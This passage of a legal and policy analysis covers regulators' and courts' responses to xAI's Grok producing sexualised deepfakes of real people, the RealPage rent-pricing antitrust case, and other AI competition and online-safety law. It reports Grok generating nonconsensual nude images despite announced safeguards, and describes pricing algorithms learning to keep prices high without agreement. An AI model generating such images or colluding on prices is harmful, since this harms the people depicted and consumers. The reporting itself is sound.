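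The same defence worked much better for Rytr in the United States, where the FTC wanted evidence that the company knew, or should have known, that its customers were deceiving people. Canadian privacy law does not require such proof, so the commissioner only had to show that the companies had used personal information without valid consent.

His reasoning could go too far if regulators applied it to all pictures. An online photo editor also collects and alters photographs of people who have not given permission, but few people would want it to seek express consent from every guest in a wedding picture. The commissioner avoided this problem by limiting his investigation to sexualised deepfakes, realistic fakes showing people in sexual situations.

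The commissioner also found that X and xAI had broken Canada's rule that businesses may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. He accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that made sexual images of people without their consent. He thought they could have added strong safeguards before the launch at a comparable cost. He acknowledged that checking the consent of everyone in a picture might be impractical on a site like X, but the companies had chosen to build their service that way.

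The companies' risk assessments supported this finding. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because the account did not process any new kind of data. But @Grok's answers are visible to everyone in the thread, and most of the reported abuse happened there. xAI had also rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. X Corp. did not add Grok Imagine to its assessment until March 2026, eight months after the model's release. In the new version, X Corp. presented the events of December as evidence that its incident response system worked.

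### What the companies agreed to do

The commissioner made five main recommendations:

- suspend Grok Imagine on all the companies' products until they could show that their safeguards prevented sexualised deepfakes;
- introduce, within six months, a formal process for finding and reducing the privacy risks of new products;
- provide an independent audit of the safeguards every year until the problem is fully resolved;
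- show, within six months, that they regularly look for images that get past the safeguards;
- report within three months on better warnings to users, better ways to report images, and more testing before release.

The companies disagreed with the commissioner's findings but accepted every recommendation except the suspension, which was the only one that would have stopped the images at once. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded", meaning the companies had broken the law. He also declared it unresolved, because they had not shown that their new safeguards worked.

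The companies faced no penalty for refusing the suspension. In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), a press release about the case, Dufresne asked for the power to issue orders and fines. He got further than any of the five authorities that opened cases around the same time, and he published detailed reasoning that others can use. But the six-month deadlines run until about mid-December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the companies have kept their most important promises.

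### What the Online Safety Act does not cover

Ofcom, which regulates online safety in the UK, has much stronger powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023 it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later.

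But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services on which people share material with each other or search for it. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot that fails one of these conditions comes under the Act, but only for some of what it produces.

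| What happens to the image | What the Act requires of the service |
|---|---|
| Users share it with each other, for example on X | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and remove them quickly |
| Somebody finds it in or through search results | Comply with duties on illegal content and children's safety |
| A chatbot makes a pornographic image for one user, who does not share it there | Use effective age checks to keep children away from it |
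| A chatbot makes an image that is not pornographic for one user, without searching the web | Nothing |

If a man uses Grok to make a pornographic picture of a colleague and posts it on X, X has to deal with it as illegal content. But if he makes it in the standalone Grok app and keeps it on his phone, the Act requires xAI to check that he is an adult, which does not protect the colleague. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, though it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks. Since 6 February it has been a crime in the UK to create such a picture or ask for one, but Ofcom's powers over chatbot companies did not change.

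Data protection law is older and more general than online safety law, but it covered more of the harm in this case, because xAI processes a real person's photograph whether or not the user shares the result. The ICO (2026) opened investigations into X and xAI on the same day that Ofcom explained the limits of its powers. The investigations cover the development of Grok as well as its use.

The EU's Digital Services Act also makes it easier to act against X than against a separate chatbot, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had done this for the Grok functions on its platform, and whether it had sent the Commission a risk report before adding them.

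X seems to have a weak defence. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the company assessed Grok in none of its three published annual risk reports. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X had no right to leave it out. If the Commission disagrees, other platforms will be able to avoid scrutiny of a risky product by not mentioning it. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

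### Where the cases stand

| Authority | Law | Opened in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | 12 January | Open, but narrower since 14 October |
| California attorney general | State laws | 14 January | Sent a letter on 16 January; no known lawsuit |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law | 15 January | Found breaches on 11 June; unresolved |
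| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | Open |
| ICO (UK) | UK data protection law | 3 February | No known outcome |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | 17 February | No known outcome |
| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | State consumer laws | 23 November | Lawsuits pending |

Ofcom has obtained one change, but it had little to do with Grok. Its staff found that users who had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator then stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them. It is now concentrating on illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Illegal content was the main reason for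 the investigation, so this focus is sensible, but Ofcom chose it nine months after the investigation began. It promised another update before the end of 2026 and had not published one by early December.

The European Commission may take much longer. It opened a case against Meta under the same law in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in the autumn of 2028. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

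The Commission has already shown that it can make X change. It fined the company €120 million in late 2025 in a case that was not about Grok, and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's proposed corrections in July 2026. Vergnolle fears that pressure from the US government will weaken the Commission's enforcement. She thinks that if the Commission cannot act firmly over images of child abuse, it will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design.

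Ireland's Data Protection Commission is X's lead regulator for the whole EU under the GDPR, because X has its European base there. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for processing people's pictures, built in safeguards from the start and carried out the required risk assessment. In 2024 it had taken urgent court action over Grok's training data, but this time it announced an ordinary inquiry.

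### The Dutch court order

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent injunction rather than wait for the regulators. A fund for victims supported the request. Offlimits relied on several laws, including the right to privacy, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, and Dutch criminal and civil law.

xAI told the court that it had already taken measures against such images. Shortly before the hearing on 12 March, Offlimits produced a video of a nude person made with Grok, and the court dismissed xAI's claim, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. A single working example was enough to cast doubt on the company's assurances. Regulators could run the same kind of test.

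On 26 March, two weeks after the hearing, the court prohibited Grok from making or distributing images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit permission. It also banned generating child sexual abuse material there. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, called the order the first binding injunction of its kind from a European court.

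Each of three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). The penalties therefore reach their maximum, €30 million in total, after 100 days of disobedience. For companies of this size, the money may matter less than another part of the order, which bars xAI from offering Grok on X while it is in breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

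Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives, so xAI can be sure of protecting Dutch residents only if it switches the function off everywhere. The argument makes practical sense, but the court's order covers the Netherlands and is a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment, so a woman in Canada, for example, cannot rely on it.

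The case still shows that existing law was enough to get an urgent order. Offlimits had access to a judge who could impose a daily penalty within weeks, which the Canadian commissioner lacked. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is bringing a similar claim against xAI for invasion of privacy, ABC News reported in June (*UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). By late July she was asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

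### American consumer law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted quickly, opening an investigation on 14 January and sending xAI a letter two days later demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images. According to CalMatters (2026), he cited the state's public decency laws and a two-week-old law on deepfake pornography. He does not appear to have sued.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their general consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported Virginia's allegation that the companies removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users to a product that lagged its rivals. The state also says that Grok's published instructions told it to assume users had good intentions.

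Virginia's best argument is that the companies' promises were misleading. In January, X announced changes that were supposed to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes, but the state alleges that people could still make such images with the standalone app and website. Its lawyers can compare the announcement with what the app did afterwards, much as the FTC did with Workado's accuracy claim.

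Consumer law protects consumers, but the woman in the picture may never have used X or Grok, and a false statement about filters did not mislead her if she never read it. Virginia argues that the companies misled their users about how well they would be protected from seeing harmful images. That argument may win the case, but it treats the people who saw the pictures as the main victims.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 violations would cost the companies $25 million. Both states also want court orders against further violations and the surrender of any profits. SpaceX Super Intelligence said that such images have "no place on X or in Grok" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. The states sued about 11 months after the images began to spread, and their evidence so far relies heavily on news reports.

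They may also find it safer to rely on general law than on a new law. An appeals court has blocked Minnesota's law against software that undresses people in photos, after xAI sued (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

### What changed Grok, and when

The companies made their most important early changes in January. On the 8th, xAI blocked the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people and limited image generation through that account to paying X subscribers. On the 14th, it extended the block on sexualised images to Grok on X and the standalone app.

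None of the six authorities had opened a formal case by 8 January. Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January, and the ICO had contacted both companies by 7 January, so informal questions from regulators may have helped. But the companies also faced worldwide outrage, and outsiders can't tell which pressure mattered more. Rankin describes the limit on non-paying users as a response to the backlash, which included temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia. A ban takes away users immediately, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT did.

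Clear prohibitions also seem to have had some effect. CalMatters reported that xAI had blocked Grok's use in places where generating pictures of people in bikinis is illegal.

A regulator deserves more of the credit for the second set of changes. In response to the Canadian commissioner's preliminary findings, xAI said it had stopped non-paying users from making images in the main image section of its standalone app, and had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. The Dutch court order came during the Canadian investigation, so it may also have contributed.

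The January measures probably prevented a lot of harm. AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in over half the images it sampled around the end of December, but in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner in March that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half. The two figures measure different things, and X did not say how many violations there had been, so the remaining half could still have been enough to do serious harm.

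The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that people could still make and share these images on X after the January changes, and Offlimits made its video in March. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform, though some of it could have been made before the January changes. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that new images continued to appear, including from paying customers, and that restricting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

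## Pricing software and control of AI markets

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 for helping landlords raise rents together, and settled in November 2025 without getting any money. Landlords have agreed to pay renters about $360 million, but only to settle private lawsuits. European authorities have acted faster in a different kind of case, ordering Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp before finishing their investigation.

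### How shared software can raise rents

RealPage's two main pricing products took confidential data straight from the programs landlords use to run their buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court, the data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and forecasts of how many flats would be empty. RealPage used one landlord's data to train its models and to recommend rents to that landlord's rivals.

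A hypothetical landlord lets 96 of its 100 flats at $1,500 a month, for an income of $144,000. If it alone raises the rent to $1,600, some tenants move to cheaper buildings nearby, so it lets only 85 flats and earns $136,000. If the other buildings raise their rents too, tenants have fewer cheap alternatives, and it might let 92 flats and earn $147,200. The increase raises the landlord's income only if rivals also raise their rents, and competition normally keeps rents down because no landlord can count on rivals to do so.

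Shared software can make landlords more confident that their rivals will raise rents too. A RealPage executive told one landlord that competitors' data could show where it "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". RealPage also built in rules that favoured high rents. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. Landlords could set it to accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers monitored whether landlords followed them.

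RealPage says its data historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal (2025), a property news site. Some evidence supports part of this claim. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with pricing software cut rents more than others in bad times and raised them more in good times. They also found signs of coordination between landlords who used the same software. Pricing software can therefore help landlords respond to the market while also weakening competition.

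### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. RealPage signed a separate contract with each landlord, and no contract bound one landlord to another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with RealPage as the hub and its contracts as the spokes. To prove that the landlords fixed prices together, a prosecutor must also show a "rim", some understanding among the landlords themselves.

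Courts can infer that understanding without evidence of a meeting. In 1939 the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired after a cinema operator sent them all the same letter, which named every recipient. Each distributor knew that the plan in the letter would work only if the others joined, and they all went along with it.

The Justice Department had similar evidence against the landlords. It alleged that they knew RealPage had designed the software to align prices. One landlord said he liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, and added, "That's classic price fixing". In January 2025, the department added six landlords to the case and accused them of contacting competitors' senior managers directly about rents. Prosecutors used that kind of evidence long before pricing software existed.

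The department also argued that each landlord's agreement to share confidential data with RealPage, and to use rival landlords' data in return, harmed competition in itself. This theory didn't require an agreement among the landlords.

Collusion law is harder to apply when the software does not pool private data. In August 2025 a federal appeal court rejected a claim by guests of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The guests did not allege that the program shared one hotel's confidential information with another. The court held that competitors do not restrain trade just by buying the same software.

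The law has even more trouble with programs that learn on their own to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each was designed only to maximise its own profit, and they could not communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other temporarily cut its price too, and then both prices gradually rose again. Cartels discourage cheating in the same way, but in the simulation no person had agreed to fix prices.

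These programs needed very long training in an unusually stable market, so the experiment doesn't prove that the same thing happens in shops. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found more worrying evidence at German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it.

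Even if a regulator could show that two pricing programs had learned to avoid competing, it would struggle to say what their owners should have done differently. Matching a rival's posted price is lawful, so a court can hardly order a petrol station to use software that ignores a nearby rival's prices.

### The settlement with RealPage

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price* (2025) called it one of the first cases to accuse companies of coordinating through software. The department also accused RealPage of illegally maintaining a monopoly, with about 80% of the market for pricing software for landlords. It argued that other suppliers could not compete unless they also collected landlords' confidential data.

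RealPage agreed to these terms in November 2025:

| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use private data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease |
| Location | Train existing models on differences between states or larger regions, but not between cities |
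| Price floors and ceilings | Let prices go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling, and let each landlord set the limit |
| Oversight | Pay for a monitor for three years, which the department can extend by 18 months, and let the department inspect its code |
| Duration | Obey for seven years, or for as little as four if the department decides that is enough |
| Money | Nothing |

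The age limit is sensible because last year's rents reveal much less about a rival's plans than this week's. The department chose 12 months because that is the most common lease length. As an exception, RealPage may use another owner's data for new buildings, which have no rental history, but only from a different metropolitan area.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that the settlement contained no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. A penalty was unlikely because the Justice Department generally cannot fine a company in a civil antitrust case. It can seek fines in a criminal case, but it would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

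Critics quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called the deal a "sham settlement" because landlords can still fix prices using public data. Gail Slater, who led the department's antitrust division at the time, said it was "as good as any relief we would get".

The critics have found a real gap, because rents may still move together if most landlords in a city use one program based on public advertisements. But advertised rents are less useful for coordination than signed leases and forecasts of empty flats, and RealPage also had to change the rules that kept prices from falling. At a trial, the department might have won a broader order, or it might have lost and left RealPage free to use all of this data. The recent Las Vegas ruling showed that judges may be sceptical of claims about pricing software, although the program in that case did not pool private data.

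A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, almost 21 months after the department sued (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's lawyers had said the judgment would "bless" its existing product changes as well as future ones, so some of the terms may only have made permanent what the company was already doing. It is too early to know whether rents have fallen as a result.

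### What the landlords paid

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, almost two years before the Justice Department did. US law lets private plaintiffs in antitrust cases recover three times their losses, which gives defendants a strong reason to settle. A court in Tennessee approved settlements with dozens of landlords on 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

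States also made their own deals. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 homes, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, but a court had yet to approve the deal when Courthouse News reported on it in March 2026. A US judge approved a second $7 million deal, between LivCor and states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The District of Columbia settled with two landlords in June, according to Brown's *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case* (2026), and with two more in September, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

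| Who pays | Who brought the claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of landlords | Renters | $359.9 million |
| Greystar | Nine states | $7 million |
| LivCor | Nine states | $7 million |
| Two landlords | District of Columbia | $1.4 million |
| Two other landlords | District of Columbia | $9.3 million |
| RealPage | Justice Department | None |

The renters therefore won more than 14 times as much as the states and the District of Columbia did in these four deals. They can claim a share if they rented a home in a building licensed to use RealPage's software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, gives 29 January 2027 as the deadline for claims. The site does not list RealPage among the settling companies.

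In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023. If that rough estimate is right, the $360 million fund would cover less than a tenth of one year's losses, even before legal fees.

The private settlements have also limited the damages states can claim. In July 2026 a judge ruled that four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages for residents already covered by the private deals (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* lists them). The ruling prevents landlords from paying twice for the same loss, but it also means that a state cannot get more for its renters if the renters' lawyers settled for too little.

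RealPage still faces several states in court. It has argued that its federal settlement makes their antitrust claims moot, which the states dispute (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). WSOC-TV in Charlotte confirmed that North Carolina was continuing its case. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial against RealPage and several landlords (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

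### New laws on pricing algorithms

Some legislators have acted without waiting for the courts. In October 2025, New York passed a law banning landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. The ban applies even if the data is public, so it closes the gap that critics found in the federal settlement. It also covers landlords who use such software recklessly, which makes it harder for them to claim they did not know how it worked.

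Since January 2026, California's main antitrust statute has banned companies in every industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement and from coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. The first ban adds little, because the agreement was already illegal. A less noticed change to what plaintiffs must plead may matter more. Their complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the companies, so more cases should get far enough for plaintiffs to see the companies' internal records.

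San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed. These bans focus on rivals' private data, so they are closer to the federal settlement than to New York's law.

RealPage responded by suing Berkeley, California, in April 2025 and New York in November, arguing that the constitution protects its recommendations as speech. Berkeley put its ban on hold. No state or city appears to have announced a penalty under any of these laws, so their main effect so far may be on the advice lawyers give landlords.

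None of these laws fully solves the problem of separate programs that learn to match prices. New York's law applies only to software that gathers data from several landlords, and California's applies only where there is an agreement or coercion. Two petrol stations with separate programs that react only to each other's posted prices would probably fall outside both.

### Meta and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

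The second main part of competition law covers dominant companies. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to bar companies whose main product was an AI assistant from offering it there. The ban applied to existing chatbots from 15 January 2026. People could still talk to Meta's own assistant in WhatsApp, but not to ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

An ordinary abuse-of-dominance case is too slow to help a chatbot company that is losing users now. The European Commission took almost seven years to decide that Google had favoured its own shopping service, and Google's appeals lasted another seven. But competition authorities can order interim measures, which make a company change its conduct while the investigation continues. To order them, the Commission must show that the company appears to have broken the law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable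 damage to competition.

Italy's competition authority used this power first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it added the new terms to the case. In December it ordered Meta to suspend those terms, so existing chatbots in Italy never had to leave WhatsApp.

The Commission opened its own case that December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the suspected breach and lets the company reply. Meta then offered to restore rivals' access for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

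On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). Meta risks a fine if it disobeys. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

Meta said it would appeal and called the decision "regulatory overreach" because OpenAI would get a free service that many European companies pay for. This is a fair point about OpenAI, which has little need for a subsidy, but smaller chatbot makers also lost access. Meta had let all of them use WhatsApp on the earlier terms until it had its own assistant to promote. Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, published in October 2026, according to MLex's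 summary, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The Commission's order came about six months after it opened the case, which is very fast for competition law. It was still almost five months too late to prevent the ban, whereas Italy had acted in time. The Commission had last ordered interim measures in an antitrust case in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom, so it has little recent practice in using them. Acting this quickly also risks making Meta carry its rivals' messages for up to three years before the Commission finds that it did nothing wrong.

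### Google's broken promises in France

In April 2020, France's competition authority issued an interim order requiring Google to negotiate in good faith with news publishers over payment for showing their articles. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for not complying properly. In 2022, Google made binding commitments about how it would negotiate.

In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking several of those commitments. One breach concerned Bard, a chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. Google had trained the underlying model on publishers' articles without telling them or the authority. Until September 2023, it also gave publishers no technical way to keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how they appeared in other Google services.

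Like Italy's regulator in its case against OpenAI, the authority penalised a failure to inform people and left a harder question open, in this case whether Google needed the publishers' permission to train on their articles. But the result was more durable than Italy's because Google agreed not to contest the facts in return for a settlement.

This fine is a poor model for cases against other AI developers. The authority could act because Google had already made detailed promises in a dispute that began years before Bard. A developer that had made no such promises could have trained its chatbot on the same articles without committing any of the breaches in this case.

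### Kakao Mobility's taxi algorithm

Competition authorities also lose cases about algorithms. Kakao Mobility runs South Korea's dominant taxi app and a taxi franchise. In 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined it about 27 billion won (roughly $20 million) for secretly adjusting the app to send more passengers to franchise drivers.

The dispute was largely about the acceptance rate, the share of offered trips that a driver takes. From 2020 Kakao's algorithm favoured drivers with high acceptance rates. Franchise drivers accepted most trips, partly because the app assigned trips to them automatically, while other drivers could see the destination and turn down short journeys. The regulator argued that Kakao had chosen a measure that looked neutral but would nearly always favour its franchise drivers.

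The Seoul High Court cancelled Kakao's fine in May 2025. It accepted that favouring drivers who rarely refuse trips had a reasonable purpose, because passengers get a taxi sooner. It was not persuaded that Kakao had unfairly discriminated against other drivers or restricted competition.

The ruling shows how hard it is to challenge a ranking rule that also benefits customers. The Korean regulator had to prove that the ranking itself was unfair. The Australian regulator did not have to prove this against Trivago, which lost because it had misled people about its ranking. The Korean regulator's case would have been much stronger with evidence that a different rule would have found passengers a taxi just as quickly while giving the franchise less advantage.

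### When AI companies want to slow down together

Competition law can also make it harder for companies to reduce the risks of AI. If rivals agree to delay their next models, they restrict supply, as a cartel does when its members agree to produce less.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

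Like prosecutors in a pricing case, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. Executives can share an opinion about AI without having agreed to do anything. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. The claim would be much stronger if the companies had privately agreed on a date or a maximum size for their next models.

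Such a deal could be illegal even if it were well intended. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

Altman is probably right about a lot of safety work. Companies can share test methods or warn each other about security flaws without limiting what anyone sells, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026. Amodei's request makes more sense for a joint pause, because companies may be unwilling to start one without knowing that their rivals will stop too.

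In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing test results, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing over a joint pause. A broad exemption would also be risky because the largest developers could use safety talks to agree on rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

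## Where special laws proved necessary

Legislators have passed more AI laws than they needed. In many of the cases so far, older law covered the conduct, but the regulator failed because it could not impose a fine, could not collect one, or was the wrong authority. A statute about AI would not have solved those problems. New laws were needed where victims had no claim under existing law, or where companies had no duty to check their software before it hurt somebody.

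### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| No law covers the conduct | Separate pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement | A new rule |
| The regulator cannot fine or give orders | Canada's privacy commissioner could not make xAI suspend Grok's image tool | Stronger powers under the existing law |
| The company has no duty before harm occurs | No American statute told Rite Aid to test its face recognition | A new duty in the United States; mostly better enforcement in Europe |
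| No regulator has effective jurisdiction | European authorities cannot collect their fines from Clearview AI | Agreements to enforce fines abroad |

Legislators can give regulators the powers they lack without mentioning AI. Canada's privacy law already covered fake nudes of real people, and the commissioner needed only the power to issue orders and fines. The FTC has a similar problem with refunds. It told the Senate that for forty years it had obtained the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases through Section 13(b), which it can no longer use for that purpose. If Congress restored that power, it would help customers of a dishonest car dealer as much as customers of Air AI.

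A new AI law does not solve the jurisdiction problem either. European regulators still could not collect money from Clearview. Italy lost its fine against OpenAI because of a flaw in the GDPR's rules on pending cases, which an AI law would not fix.

The argument for new law is stronger where companies have no duty to act before harm occurs. In Europe, the GDPR already requires them to assess risky processing in advance. In the United States, the FTC could charge Rite Aid only by showing that its untested system had injured customers or was likely to. Massachusetts treated the lender Earnest's failure to test its models as unfair, but the resulting settlement binds only Earnest. A statute can require all lenders to run the same tests, starting on the same date.

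Some conduct falls completely outside the older laws. New York's and California's pricing statutes have not solved the problem of programs that learn to match prices on their own. Legislators have done more about intimate images and companion chatbots.

### The Take It Down Act

An American who finds a fake nude of herself on a website may have no useful claim against the site. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Consumer law may not help her either, because it protects people whom a platform has misled, and she may never have used the site.

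The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gives victims a direct remedy. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires platforms to offer a way to report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know about. The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for material from users, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick.

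The Act lets the FTC seek up to $53,088 per violation, even for a first offence, which it cannot do under Section 5 alone. If a court counted each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe about $5.3 million. The FTC would only need to show when the platform received a valid request and that the picture was still online two days later. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) advises platforms to give each request a number, which would make such cases easier to prove.

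Companies had a year to prepare, so the removal duty began only on 19 May 2026, almost five months after people started using Grok to undress strangers. That day the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no process for making them. It also warned 12 "nudify" sites by letter to "immediately come into compliance" or face legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

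The FTC was still inviting complaints in late September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a case or penalty under the Act by early December. Six and a half months is not long for an FTC investigation, but victims were supposed to get help within two days, and nobody has published figures on how often they do.

The Justice Department, which enforces the Act's criminal provisions, has moved faster. In *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), the partisan news site Raw Story described a "flurry of prosecutions" that cite the Act, but said some raised serious questions.

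The Act has two weaknesses against generative AI. First, platforms must remove identical copies of a reported image, but a user with an image generator can make a slightly different picture in seconds, and the victim may need to send another request to have it removed. Second, the removal duty covers published images, not the tools that make them. The FTC said in its letters that it had reason to believe the nudify sites were "covered platforms". A site that shows each picture only to the customer who ordered it may dispute that, and no court appears to have decided the question.

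The Act also puts lawful speech at risk. It protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be legal. A platform that has 48 hours to decide and faces a large penalty for leaving a picture up has a strong incentive to delete anything that somebody reports.

### Making an image without sharing it

The Take It Down Act does not apply to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone, because he has not published it. In Britain, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Older laws already dealt with sexual images of children.

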